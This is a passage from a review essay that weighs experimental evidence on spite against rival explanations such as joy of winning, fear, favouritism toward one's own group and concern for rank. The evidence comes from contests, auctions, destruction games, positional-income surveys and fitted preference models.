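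Spite could cause overbidding, but it can account for only a small part of the typical amount unless competition makes people far more spiteful than they otherwise are. A player who wins also deprives the rival of 100, so if both players have the same w, each should buy 25 × (1 − w) tickets. Buying 43 tickets would require a w of −0.72. People with such a w would pay €1 to destroy €1.40 of a stranger's money, and would turn down an offer of 40% of the money in an ultimatum game. Few of the students whom Bauer and colleagues tested alone would harm a peaceful stranger, even at a far lower price.

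Joy of winning is a simpler explanation. A player who values winning at 72 more than the prize will also buy 43 tickets. She should make the same choice as a player with a w of −0.72 against any number of tickets the rival might buy. This is a problem for experiments such as one by Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen (2008), who used the strategy method to look for spite in contests, because even a complete list of a player's responses would be the same under either motive.

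Experimenters use contests for a worthless prize to measure joy of winning separately from spite. A spiteful player has no reason to bid in one, because the rival gains no money by winning, but someone who enjoys winning may bid anyway. Joy of winning seems to vary a good deal from person to person, and Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, suggest that this variation may explain the overspending in their contests.

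Mistakes are another likely cause of overbidding. A player who can spend anything from 0 to 100 and picks a number at random will spend 50 on average, twice the selfish amount. People may also misjudge their chances. Risk aversion is a weaker explanation. Buying a ticket exchanges certain money for a gamble, so cautious players should usually buy fewer tickets.

In an experiment reported by Sheremeta, participants overbid less when they had to earn their starting money. A constant w does not explain this, because a rival's loss should be worth the same number of euros to a spiteful bidder whether she earned her starting money or received it as a gift. The result makes more sense if people are careless with money they did not earn.

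Sheremeta (2016) tested many of these explanations together in an eight-part experiment. He found significant support for the existing theories, including the wish to earn more than others, but impulsivity was the most important factor. It remains unclear what the impulsive players wanted, since a person can bid on impulse because she loves winning, can't bear to see a rival win, or hasn't worked out the odds.

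### Driving up the winner's price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best for herself by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. If she bids more, the only additional auctions she can win are those in which she would pay at least that much.

But her bid can also set the price for someone else. Suppose an item is worth 60 to her, and a rival bids 100. If she bids 60, he pays 60. If she bids 90, he pays 30 more and she still pays nothing. She risks a loss, though, because if he has bid only 80, she wins and pays 80 for something worth 60 to her.

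A small overbid in a second-price auction carries very little risk. If a bidder values the item at 60 and bids 61, she can lose at most 1, and only if the highest rival bid falls between 60 and 61. Even a slightly spiteful bidder should therefore bid a little above her value, and bidders in laboratory auctions do overbid more often than they underbid.

Karakostas and colleagues nevertheless left these auctions out of their analysis because they found no clear rule for separating spite from other reasons to overbid. They find it more convincing that many bidders are under the illusion that a higher bid improves their chances of winning at little cost. Other researchers have linked overbidding to cognitive ability, experience and the information that bidders receive. Bidders also overbid less when losing money has worse consequences, but this doesn't help to identify the motive, because those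 consequences would discourage a spiteful bidder as well as an overoptimistic one. Replacing the rival with a computer program would be more informative, because a spiteful bidder would have no one to hurt and should stop overbidding, while a confused one would carry on.

### After the competition

Competing may also make people more hostile afterwards. In some of the envelope-stuffing sessions, a $25 bonus depended only on the supervisor's assessment, so the students' reports about one another had no effect on anyone's pay. The students still credited one another with almost one quality-adjusted envelope fewer than the letter carrier did, whereas students in the sessions without a bonus were slightly generous. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this under-reporting was an emotional response to competition. They roughly estimate that this response could account for 47% of the under-reporting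 in the sessions where lying could help a student win.

The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and nobody lost money because of the reports. Some students may have sincerely judged a rival's handwriting more harshly than a colleague's. The result is therefore better evidence of a sour mood than of a willingness to pay for someone else's loss.

Fear of being sabotaged may lead to more sabotage. In the sessions where reports could decide the bonus, only 60% of students expected the others to report their output correctly. Across the experiment, students who expected honest counts undercounted other people's envelopes less, much as players in destruction games spare partners they expect to be peaceful.

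Jauernig and Uhl (2019) studied money burning after a tournament. Karakostas and colleagues cite the study as an example of spiteful destruction, but players who gave up the option to burn suffered less harm, which suggests that fear was part of the motive. A tournament can also leave the winner richer than the loser, so testing whether competition itself makes people destructive requires a comparison group with the same earnings gap but no contest.

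## Harm across group lines and under scarcity

The rivals in these contests were strangers with no quarrel before the experiment. Ethnic groups, football crowds and political parties often have one, so we might expect more spite between them. But a person who treats another group (an out-group) worse than her own (the in-group) may simply care more about her own, without wishing the other any harm. Favoring the in-group requires only a higher w toward its members, whereas spite requires a negative w toward the out-group.

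### Punishing on behalf of one's own group

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), in *Parochial altruism in humans*, ran the third-party punishment game with two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. As in the fieldwork by Henrich and colleagues, a third player could pay 1 to take 3 from a first player who had shared money unfairly with a second. Players never learned one another's names, but the third player knew which group each of the other two came from.

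Third players protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whether the offender was an insider or an outsider. A third player spiteful enough toward the other group to pay to punish its members would have done so whoever the victim was. Envy or dislike of the offender can't explain the difference either, because the offender has the same amount of money whichever group the victim belongs to. The third players seem to have cared more about their own group's members and punished whoever had wronged them.

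First players expected leniency when the third player, who could punish them, was from their own group, and they broke the sharing norm more often in that case.

The offender's group has mattered more in other experiments. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that bystanders have often punished outsiders more harshly than insiders, but that some studies found the reverse. A general hostility to outsiders cannot explain both results. People may sometimes hold members of their own group to a higher standard because they have to live with them.

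### Helping insiders without hurting outsiders

In many conflicts, the same act helps one side and hurts the other, so nobody can tell why a person took part. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv addressed this in 2008 with a game for two groups of three. Suppose each player has tokens worth 2 apiece. A player can keep a token or put it into a pool that pays 1 to each member of her group, herself included, and takes 1 from each of the three outsiders. Contributing costs her 1 on balance, gives her two groupmates 2 in total and costs the outsiders 3. She will contribute if

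2 × (w toward groupmates) − 3 × (w toward outsiders) > 1

A player who wishes everyone well, with a w of 0.6 toward her groupmates and 0.05 toward outsiders, will contribute because 1.2 − 0.15 is more than 1. A spiteful player who cares nothing for her groupmates but has a w of −0.4 toward outsiders will also contribute.

Halevy and colleagues then added another pool, which helps the player's group just as much but doesn't affect outsiders. A player who only wants to help the group will now switch to the harmless pool, while a spiteful player will stay with the harmful one. Choosing between the pools costs nothing, so even a slight dislike of outsiders should be enough to make a contributor choose the harmful pool.

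In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015), contributions to a pool that harmed the other group were about 30% when it was the only pool and about 6% when players also had a harmless one. Total contributions rose when the harmless pool was available, which suggests that some people had held back to avoid hurting the other group. The pattern was similar in a later experiment that gave the groups a history of conflict by having them first play several rounds with only the harmful pool.

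The experimenters had created these groups, and the members had little reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm therefore ran the game online with 395 fans of four German football clubs. They matched each group of three fans with fans of the same club, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund supporters. Each fan had €40 to keep or contribute.

With both pools available, 56% of the fans helped their own group without harming the other, and 23% chose to harm the other group as well. The fans did far more harm than the laboratory groups, but hatred of rivals does not explain this, because the strength of the rivalry made no difference. Some fans may have wanted to win against anyone, including other supporters of their own club. The stakes were also low, since only six participants were paid and the €40 was therefore worth about 60 cents on average.

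Rivalry mattered more when hostility meant withholding help. In another version, fans could benefit only their own group or, at the same cost to themselves, both groups. Overall, 35% left the other group out, but 60% did so when that group supported a bitter rival.

A constant w cannot explain why rivalry affected one version and not the other, because both the harmful pool and the refusal to help leave outsiders poorer than they could have been, at no extra cost to the chooser. Weisel and Böhm suggest that people judge harming someone more severely than failing to help them. If so, experiments in which destruction is the only hostile option will miss much of the ill will between groups.

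The same researchers repeated the study with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Rivalry between those parties again made students more likely to withhold help, but not to do harm. But the students regarded the far-right National Democratic Party as morally opposed to them, and when they faced its supporters, about half of those who contributed chose the harmful pool. In the version about helping, 85% of contributors denied these opponents a benefit they could have given at no extra cost. This looks much more like a negative w toward particular people, though the students may have seen it as punishment for the party's views.

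### Roma and majority students in Slovakia

Players in a destruction game cannot help their own group, so a wish to help it cannot explain why someone pays to harm an outsider. If 10% of people destroy an outsider's money and 5% destroy an insider's, the difference could reflect hostility to outsiders or favoritism toward insiders. Adding a target whose group is unknown would help distinguish the two, since a 10% rate for that target would suggest favoritism and a 5% rate would suggest hostility.

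Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018), in *Social contagion of ethnic hostility*, studied 327 adolescents from the Slavic majority in eastern Slovakia, where many people are hostile to the Roma minority. Each student had €2 and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of a partner's money. A list of 20 typical names showed whether the partner, from a distant school, was Roma or from the majority. Three classmates chose one after another, in random order and in view of each other. A random draw then determined whose choice applied to all three.

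Students who chose first treated the two kinds of partner almost alike. Those who chose later did not:

| What the student had seen | Destroyed a Roma partner's money | Destroyed a majority partner's money |
|---|---|---|
| One peaceful classmate | 19% | 23% |
| One destructive classmate | 77% | 51% |
| Two classmates, at least one peaceful | 18% | 29% |
| Two destructive classmates | 88% | 67% |

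Seeing one destructive classmate instead of a peaceful one raised the rate of destruction by 58 percentage points when the victim was Roma and by 28 when the victim was from the majority, so the effect was about twice as large for Roma victims. Jeon and Mago say in their review that students were more than twice as likely to imitate destruction against Roma, but the imitation rates were 77% against Roma and 51% against the majority, a ratio of about 1.5.

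Students who had seen a classmate choose not to destroy were less destructive than those who chose first, whether their partner was Roma or from the majority. Students who had seen only destruction destroyed more than the first choosers if their partner was Roma, but hardly more if their partner was from the majority.

In 2016 the researchers asked another 204 adolescents from the region to rate how acceptable the destruction was, and paid them for matching the most common answer at their school. Most rated it inappropriate. When the story included no destructive classmate, they did not rate harming Roma as more acceptable than harming the majority. Adding a destructive classmate made them 11 percentage points more likely to rate harming Roma as appropriate, but barely changed their ratings of harm to the majority.

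A student with a fixed negative w toward Roma would have destroyed a Roma partner's money without first seeing a classmate do it. The results fit better with a weak norm against harming Roma that holds until somebody breaks it. Fear may also have contributed, because the partner could destroy the student's money too. A student who saw a classmate attack might have concluded that Roma partners were dangerous. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that classmates' choices may have changed what students believed about their partners.

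### After a war and across party lines

Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Chuah and colleagues (2019) with Acehnese and Javanese participants in Aceh, Indonesia, where a long civil conflict ended in 2005. People who had experienced the conflict destroyed more money, especially when the other player belonged to the other ethnic group. Among them, women destroyed outsiders' money more than men did.

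Exposure to war is not random, so those who lived through the worst of it may have come from poorer or more divided villages, and some may have been more hostile to begin with. Even if the conflict changed them, they may have learned to expect attacks rather than to enjoy making them. In a study by Zeitzoff (2014) in two Israeli cities, people with more personal exposure to violence were also more destructive, but they were responding to a partner who had just punished them.

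Experiments on political opponents in the United States show hostility without a recent war. Jeon and Mago report that Mill and Morgan (2022) found Americans more willing to act spitefully toward political opponents. People who had voted for Hillary Clinton were especially spiteful toward Donald Trump's supporters, while Trump's voters were more spiteful overall but treated both sides alike. Hall and Whitt (2024) found that people would reduce a political opponent's earnings, and attributed this to concern for relative status and a desire to punish. Someone who thinks the other party's voters have damaged the country may feel they deserve to lose a little money, so these choices are not clear cases of spite without a grievance.

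Chowdhury, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a one-sided destruction game with more than 400 Americans. It shows more clearly what the party label adds, because in the basic version participants knew nothing about their target, and about 11% destroyed money. When participants learned the target's politics, destruction rose among supporters of both parties. Democrats reacted strongly to the label whatever the target earned. Republicans reacted to it only when they did not know the target's income, and they were the ones who destroyed more in response to inequality.

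Fear cannot explain these results, because the target was powerless, but even a slight dislike could, because destruction was free. The groups were also fairly small, since the 400 participants were divided by party and by what they knew about the target. The difference between Democrats and Republicans needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

### Arbitrary groups and the pooled estimate

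Simunovic and colleagues (2013) assigned people to groups arbitrarily and found no significant difference between attacks on insiders and outsiders. Jeon and Mago conclude that strong identities such as ethnicity can make destruction more common, but that arbitrary group membership is not enough to do so.

The null result from Simunovic and colleagues is weak support for this, because so few people attack in their first-strike game except in self-defense that a modest dislike of outsiders would be hard to detect. Real groups do not reliably produce discrimination either. Bauer and colleagues cite a large study in Kenya that found no bias toward people's own ethnic group, despite recent ethnic violence, and the students in their own experiment did not discriminate until a classmate set the example.

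Karakostas and colleagues pooled many experiments and found only weak evidence that people are more destructive toward outsiders. Across all types of game, people harmed outsiders in 30% of opportunities, insiders in 28%, and people in experiments without groups in 29%. In destruction games alone, after adjusting for differences in design, the share of money destroyed was about 5 percentage points higher against outsiders than in experiments without groups. The standard error implies a range from roughly zero to 11 points. The share destroyed against insiders was also 3 points higher than in experiments without groups, so the gap between outsiders and insiders was only about 2 points.

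Single studies may show stronger effects than the pooled figure partly because researchers choose places where they expect hostility, such as eastern Slovakia or Aceh. The pooled figure can also include groups that mean little to their members. Averaging also shrinks an effect that appears only in certain conditions. In Slovakia, for example, the gap between Roma and majority targets was 26 points after one classmate acted destructively, but slightly negative after one acted peacefully.

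Part of the contrast is probably due to chance. A researcher who compares men with women, or one party's voters with another's, has several opportunities to find a large difference, and the largest differences in small samples tend to be exaggerated. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals prefer studies with more destruction, but journals may still prefer studies with a bigger gap between insiders and outsiders.

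The pooled estimate is limited because it compares experiments that differed in many other ways. A random comparison within one experiment is better evidence about the people who took part. The search for studies also ended in 2020, before any of the American experiments described here were published. Group hostility in destruction games therefore seems real in some settings, but it is not a general habit of harming outsiders.

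### Herders on good and poor land

Scarcity might produce spite even within a group, because people who depend on the same limited resource gain when a neighbor has less. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann tested this with 120 herders in southern Namibia (*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, 2013; published in 2014 as *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*). All were Nama, an indigenous people who graze their animals on shared land. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half where it produced less than 100.

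Each herder had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay 1 to destroy 5 of another participant's. In the low-yield area 40% did so, compared with 23.3% in the high-yield area. That is 24 people against 14, a ratio of 1.7, though Prediger and colleagues describe it as twice as often. Their p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

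The herders also said whether they expected the other player to destroy their money. The reported percentages imply the following numbers:

| Area | Expected harm and destroyed | Expected no harm and destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-yield | 14 of 15 | 10 of 45 |
| High-yield | 11 of 16 | 3 of 44 |

Almost the same number of herders in each area expected harm, so scarcity does not seem to have made them more fearful. Most of the difference in destruction between the areas came from herders who expected no harm but destroyed anyway, which is closer to spite. But this comparison is between 10 people in one area and 3 in the other, and nobody paid the herders for accurate predictions.

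Scarcity did not make people less cooperative in general. In a public goods game, herders in the low-yield area contributed an average of 4.73 dollars out of 10, compared with 4.45 in the high-yield area. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain by working together, but burn money when they can't and fear falling behind. If so, much of the destruction would reflect a wish for rank.

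The researchers argued that the land had shaped the herders' behavior and not the reverse. The difference in yield comes from the soil, population density is almost the same in both areas, and newcomers need permission to settle. Herders in both areas share a language and a religion, and the result held after adjusting for herd size.

Although 60 people took part in each area, the study compares only two areas, so some other difference between them could explain the result, such as an old dispute, a local leader or the distance to a market. Researchers would need to compare many pairs of areas, or study a change in scarcity that reached some communities by chance, to separate the effect of scarcity from such differences. Scarcity also brings several hardships at once. About 67% of livestock owners in the high-yield area kept cattle, compared with 12% in the low-yield area, and drought is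 a greater danger to the smaller herds. We cannot tell from the experiment whether competition for grass, poverty or constant worry made the difference.

Saleh (2020) studied scarcity and group lines together among Syrian refugees. Jeon and Mago report that refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy other people's money, and that refugees were more destructive toward people from other districts than toward their own neighbors. Unless refugees were assigned to districts at random, those in the worse districts may have differed from the rest before they arrived. Refugees favored their neighbors even though the district lines were recent and divided people who had fled the same war. But without knowing how they treated people whose district they didn't know, we can't tell whether they disliked outsiders or were sparing their neighbors.

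## Accepting less in order to stay ahead

In a destruction game, each player may wonder what the other is about to do. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by offering a choice between two fixed distributions of money, where there is nothing to punish and nobody can retaliate. If someone picks the distribution that gives her less, she must care about what the other person gets.

### A survey about income

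The best-known example comes from a survey by Solnick and Hemenway (1998), *Is more always better?*, which asked respondents to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others.

If "others" were a single person, someone with a constant w would choose the first world only if 50 + 25w > 100 + 200w, which means a w below −0.29. But a person who wished nobody ill might also choose it because she liked being ahead or hated being behind. She might even have a material reason, such as not wanting to be outbid for a house. Surveys of this kind tell people to assume that prices are the same in both worlds, but that's hard to imagine when your neighbors have twice your income.

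Economists call a good positional if people care how much of it they have compared with others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the results for other goods. In the 1998 survey, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional and vacation time was the least. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) reports a later survey, in which people wanted to be ahead in good things, such as restaurant meals, more than in avoiding bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work. Health and safety were among the least positional.

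Intelligence and good looks help people compete for jobs and partners, so even someone with a w of zero has a practical reason to care how she compares with others. General ill will does not explain this pattern well, since a spiteful person should also begrudge others their vacations.

Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly similar results. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 German residents and found that a smaller share wanted to be ahead in income. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, or €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, although this required a slightly less negative w (below −0.25) than the American question did. One reason may be that respondents could also say they had no preference.

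Income still had the highest share of positional answers in the German survey, and debt had the lowest, at 16.4%. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than chose the larger amount. People who often compared themselves with others gave more positional answers about everything except debt. This suggests that the answers reflect a concern with relative standing, but it doesn't show whether the motive is ambition or envy, since both involve comparing oneself with others.

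### Answers that cost nothing

Because the incomes were imaginary, respondents could say they preferred being ahead even if they wouldn't pay for it, or hide that preference out of embarrassment. Experiments that compare real and imaginary money do not show a consistent bias. *Imagine being a nice guy* describes several in which people were more selfish with real money, and one in which they were slightly more generous. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* found no difference at £1 and more selfishness with real money at £5. The best evidence about choices like those in the survey comes from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002). Some students in Barcelona made hypothetical versions of such choices, and some of their answers suggested a stronger dislike of inequality than the paper's paid experiments did.

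The original survey also had no option in which everyone had the same amount, so a respondent who disliked inequality had to choose between having twice as much as others and having half as much. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, added an equal option, and most participants then preferred equality to being ahead. He concluded that the apparent taste for status came from the design of the question. But equality is also the most respectable answer, and it may attract people who would choose differently if money were at stake.

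Macko (2025), in *Greed and Social Preferences*, used a similar design with 137 people and 11 goods, but the equal option gave people the same amount as the positional one. With the American incomes, people would choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and everyone earning $50,000. Choosing to be ahead would leave others with $25,000 less and add nothing to a person's own income, so someone who wanted others to have less would never choose equality over being ahead. Greedier participants chose equality less often, but some wanted the largest amount for themselves and some wanted to be ahead.

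### Telling the motives apart

Envy, spite and a wish for rank lead to different choices when the chooser's own money stays the same. In the table below, the chooser receives 600 whatever amount she sets for the other person.

| The other person gets | Dislikes being behind | Wants to be ahead | Wants the other to have less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 or 900 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 400 or 600 | No preference | 400 | 400 |
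| 200 or 400 | No preference | No preference | 200 |

The choice between 600 and 900 can't distinguish the three motives. The choice between 400 and 600 identifies people who only dislike being behind, because they are not behind in either case. The choice between 200 and 400 is the best test of spite, because the chooser is ahead either way.

Even this test cannot identify someone who cares about the size of her lead. Suppose each unit of her lead is worth k to her, so that her utility is

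own money + k × (own money − the other person's money)

If a person who puts weight k on her lead can pay c to destroy d of another person's money, paying loses her c(1 + k) and gains her kd. She will pay if k / (1 + k) > c/d, just as she would if she instead put a weight w of −k / (1 + k) on the other person's money. A person with a k of 0.25 therefore makes the same choices as a person with a w of −0.2. Choices between amounts for two people cannot distinguish these two motives, so researchers need other evidence, such as the reasons people give.

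### Choices with real money

Charness and Rabin describe an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf that included the first two choices in the table, with amounts in pesetas. About 33% of participants kept the other person at 600 instead of letting them have 900, but only about 11% cut the other person from 600 to 400. So most of the participants who refused to fall behind seem not to have wanted to get ahead.

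In another version, 108 people received 600 and could set the other person's amount anywhere from 300 to 1,200. Almost three-quarters chose 1,200, which left them with half as much as the other person, and 8% chose less than 600. A spiteful person should have chosen 300, while someone who only wanted to rank first could have stopped just below 600. Charness and Rabin don't report how far below 600 the 8% went.

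Fewer people kept others from getting ahead when it cost them something. Only 12% chose 600 for each person over 625 for themselves and 1,200 for the other, although a w below −0.04 would have been enough to make someone prefer the equal split. Many people who keep others from getting ahead apparently do so only when it costs them nothing.

Charness and Rabin's own experiments, with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, gave similar results. In one choice, the students received 400 whatever they did, and 8 of 26 chose to give the other player 400 instead of 750. In another, about half gave up 25 so that someone who already had as much as they did could have 350 more. They estimate that, when the chooser's own money is not at stake, about 70% of choices reflect a wish to increase the total and help the worst off, about 20% a dislike of inequality, and 10% competitiveness.

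Choosers' willingness to hold the other player back also depended on what he had done. In one game, he could keep 750 and leave the chooser with nothing, or let the chooser decide between the same two outcomes as before. When he gave up the 750, only 2 of 36 choosers held him to 400. A constant w, or a constant dislike of being behind, would have led to the same choices in both games.

None of 36 students would give up 200 to destroy another player's 800 when that player had done nothing, and only 9% did so when the other player had first turned down an equal split. In the ultimatum game, about half of responders reject an offer when doing so costs them the same amount.

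### The competitive type

Psychologists study the same preferences under the name of social value orientation, which describes how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. One common test, the Triple Dominance Measure, has nine questions with three options each. In a typical question, the options are:

- 480 points for each person (prosocial)
- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other (individualistic)
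- 480 for oneself and 80 for the other (competitive)

The competitive option gives the chooser 60 points fewer than the individualistic one and the other person 200 fewer, so only someone with a w below −0.3 would choose it. The test classifies people by the option they choose in at least six of the nine questions.

Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, analyzed the answers of 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. Of those whom one test could classify, 53.9% were prosocial, 32.4% individualistic and 13.7% competitive. The same people also took a newer test, the Slider Measure, in which they chose one of nine allocations on each of six scales. By that test, only 2.7% were competitive.

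Liu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the options on the scales. In four of the six items on the Slider Measure, a competitive person and an individualistic one want the same allocation. In one of the other two, the chooser can set the other person's amount anywhere from 15 to 85 without giving anything up. In the other, a competitor must accept 85 instead of 100 to reduce the other person's amount from 50 to 15, which requires a w below −0.43. Someone who chooses the minimum for the other person in the first of these items but won't give up 15 in the second gets an average score that counts as individualistic. A person with a w of −0.35 would therefore make the competitive choice in at least most questions on the older test but be classed as individualistic by the newer one.

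Having to give something up to harm the other person cannot explain the whole difference between the tests, because 215 of the 913 competitors on the older test came out as prosocial on the newer one. On the free item, where competitors should have left the other person with 15, their average answer was near the middle of the scale. Some may have answered carelessly or changed their minds. Only 166 people, 2.5% of those both tests could classify, were competitive on both. That is close to the share who seemed spiteful in the strictest tests in destruction and ultimatum games, but the partners here were imaginary.

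Van Lange, Otten and colleagues found that prosocial people are more common among older adults than younger ones, so studies of students may overestimate how many adults are competitive.

Fear of falling behind could also produce competitive answers. The instructions for the *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation* say that the other person is also making choices, and that each person's choices affect both people's points. Suppose a woman expects her partner to take 480 and leave her 80. If she chooses the individualistic option, she ends with 620 points and he ends with 760. If she chooses the competitive one, they both end with 560. She may give up 60 points to avoid finishing behind him, even if she has no wish to finish ahead.

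Competitors seem to expect worse of other people. In the data from Liu and colleagues, competitors identified by the older test thought that 32 out of 100 people would return a lost wallet with its money, while prosocial people thought 41 would.

### Villagers in Uttar Pradesh

Spiteful choices were much more common in Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), *Spite and Development*, which reports experiments in one of the poorest regions of India. In one set, run by Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey, villagers made paid choices between two allocations for themselves and another person. The other person came from the same village and had the same caste status, high or low, so hostility between castes could not affect the results. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out what any individual had chosen.

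In three of the seven choices, villagers could leave the other person worse off without gaining anything themselves. The amounts are in rupees, with the chooser's money listed first. Fifty rupees was about a day's wage for unskilled work.

| Harmful option | Alternative | w needed | High caste | Low caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 70 | 90 and 90 | Below 0 | 42% | 21% |
| 100 and 100 | 110 and 180 | Below −0.13 | 44% | 29% |
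| 150 and 100 | 160 and 160 | Below −0.17 | 30% | 33% |

In the last row, almost a third of the villagers gave up a fifth of a day's wage to take 60 rupees from another person. Dislike of being behind cannot explain this, because the two would otherwise have had equal amounts. They wanted either to be ahead or for the other person to have less.

The evidence of a difference between castes is weaker. High-caste villagers did more harm when it was free (p = 0.049), but with seven comparisons, one result just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance. They did not do more harm when they had to pay to get ahead of an equal. In another choice, 83% of high-caste villagers and 53% of low-caste villagers gave up 10 rupees to raise the other person from 100 to 150, which made the two equal.

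Fehr and colleagues also fitted a model to all the choices. On average, villagers of both castes placed a positive value on the other person's money when they were ahead. When they were behind, high-caste villagers placed a negative value on it, while low-caste villagers did not. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a strict social hierarchy teaches people at the top to care about status. That is plausible, but the average high-caste villager in the model is envious of people who have more, not spiteful toward people who have less.

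The researchers found even more harm in another experiment, which involved punishment. One player could entrust money to a second, who could keep the proceeds or share them. If he shared, both players had 100 rupees, the same as a third player who was watching. The third player could then pay to reduce the second player's money, at 2 rupees for every 10 taken away. Between 61% and 73% of third players, depending on the castes involved, punished a second player who had shared.

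This is about twice the share who paid to get ahead in the allocation choices, although the price was slightly higher. The setting may explain some of the difference, since third players' only task was to decide whether to punish, and the person they punished came from another village. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because the researchers excluded people who failed a test of the rules.

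The punishers' explanations suggest more than one motive. Some wanted to rank higher, such as the player who said, "I want to defeat B." Another said, "Imposing a loss in the game gives enjoyment," which is much closer to spite. But people who have just harmed a stranger may not know why they did it, or may invent a reason when an experimenter asks.

Fehr and colleagues argue from an earlier public goods experiment that such punishers want to increase their lead. About 13% of participants in that experiment contributed nothing and punished cooperators when punishment cost them less than it cost the target, but this punishment disappeared when each dollar spent removed only one dollar. However, at that price only someone with a w below −1 would punish out of spite, so almost everyone who simply wanted the cooperators to have less would have stopped too.

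## Estimating how much weight people put on others' losses

The model that Fehr and colleagues fitted to the villagers' choices gives the other person's money one weight when the chooser is ahead and another when she is behind. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) set out the best-known model of this kind to explain why the same people seem fair in some games and selfish in others. Estimates of the two weights should, in principle, show how many people are spiteful and how many are only envious.

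### Envy and spite as separate numbers

For two players, the model is:

utility = own money − α × (any shortfall) − β × (any lead)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. α measures how much a person minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. If α is 1, each unit she is behind bothers her as much as losing a unit of her own money.

Suppose she can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other player's money. If both start with 10, burning leaves her with 9 and him with 5, so her utility goes from 10 to 9 − 4β. She will burn only if β is below −0.25, meaning she enjoys being ahead. If he starts with 20, burning cuts her shortfall from 10 to 6, and her utility goes from 10 − 10α to 9 − 6α. She will then burn if α is above 0.25, whatever her β. The same choice can therefore come from spite in the first case and envy in the second. Both thresholds correspond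 to a w of −0.2, so researchers cannot distinguish the two motives using a model with a single weight.

Anyone who pays to make an equal or poorer person worse off must have a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by assuming that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α. They write that people with a negative β "clearly exist", but argue that such people hardly affect the outcome of the games they study. A responder facing a low ultimatum offer would get less than the proposer, so only her α matters. In a public goods game without punishment, anyone with a β of zero or less contributes nothing. The assumption is therefore reasonable for predicting those outcomes, but the games reveal almost nothing about how many people are spiteful.

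Fehr and Schmidt also considered whether a negative β could lead free riders to punish cooperators. They calculate that in a group of four, if punishing costs half as much as the target loses, β would have to be −3 or lower, which they call implausible. This understates the difficulty, because they count only the free rider's lead over the person he punishes and ignore the lead he loses over the other two players by paying to punish. At the price in the 16-city experiment, a free rider who is ahead of everyone loses as much lead over those two players combined as he gains over his target. No negative β could therefore make punishment worthwhile for him, but a low enough constant w could. Choices that affect larger groups can separate a love of being ahead from a wish for others to have less, which choices between two people cannot do.

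### Weights that depend on the other person

A person's α and β stay the same however the other player has behaved. Levine instead let the weight depend on how kind the chooser believes the other player to be:

weight = (own a + λ × the other's a) / (1 + λ)

Here a is a person's general kindness, from −1 to 1, and λ is how much the other player's character matters. If λ is zero, the weight is the constant w.

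Levine fitted the model to ultimatum games from four countries, using 130 demands from the last of ten rounds. About 20% of proposers demanded roughly $7 or more out of $10, 52% about $6 and 28% about $5. He treated these groups as three types of people and looked for values of *a* that would explain both their demands and the rejections. He settled on −0.9 for the first type, −0.22 for the second and 0.29 for the third, with a λ of 0.45. By this estimate, a fifth of people are very spiteful and another half mildly so.

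He could not fit the data with a λ of zero. To explain the rejections, the middle group would then have needed a w of −0.43, but proposers that spiteful would have demanded $7 instead of $6. With λ above zero, even a mildly spiteful responder can reject a greedy demand because it makes the proposer look spiteful.

The model predicted contributions well when Levine applied it to public goods games. When each token returned 0.75 to every member of the group, the model predicted that only the altruists, 28% of players, would contribute. Actual contributions were what they would have been if 29% of players in groups of four, and 24% in groups of ten, had given everything. When each token returned 0.3, the model predicted no contributions, and the equivalent figures were 0% in groups of four and 7% in groups of ten. But these results provide little evidence about the spiteful types, because spiteful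 people contribute nothing, just as selfish people would.

That part of the model predicts behavior in destruction games badly. In the model, a very spiteful person who takes a peaceful stranger for an altruist still puts a weight of (−0.9 + 0.45 × 0.29) / 1.45, or about −0.53, on his money. A fifth of the Slovak students tested by Bauer and colleagues should therefore have paid to destroy a peaceful player's money, but only 4% of those who decided alone did. Levine's 20% seems to include many people who bargain hard or resent a low offer but would not destroy a peaceful stranger's money.

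Charness and Rabin's model makes the response to bad behavior explicit. They write utility as a weighted average:

utility = (1 − v) × own money + v × the other person's money

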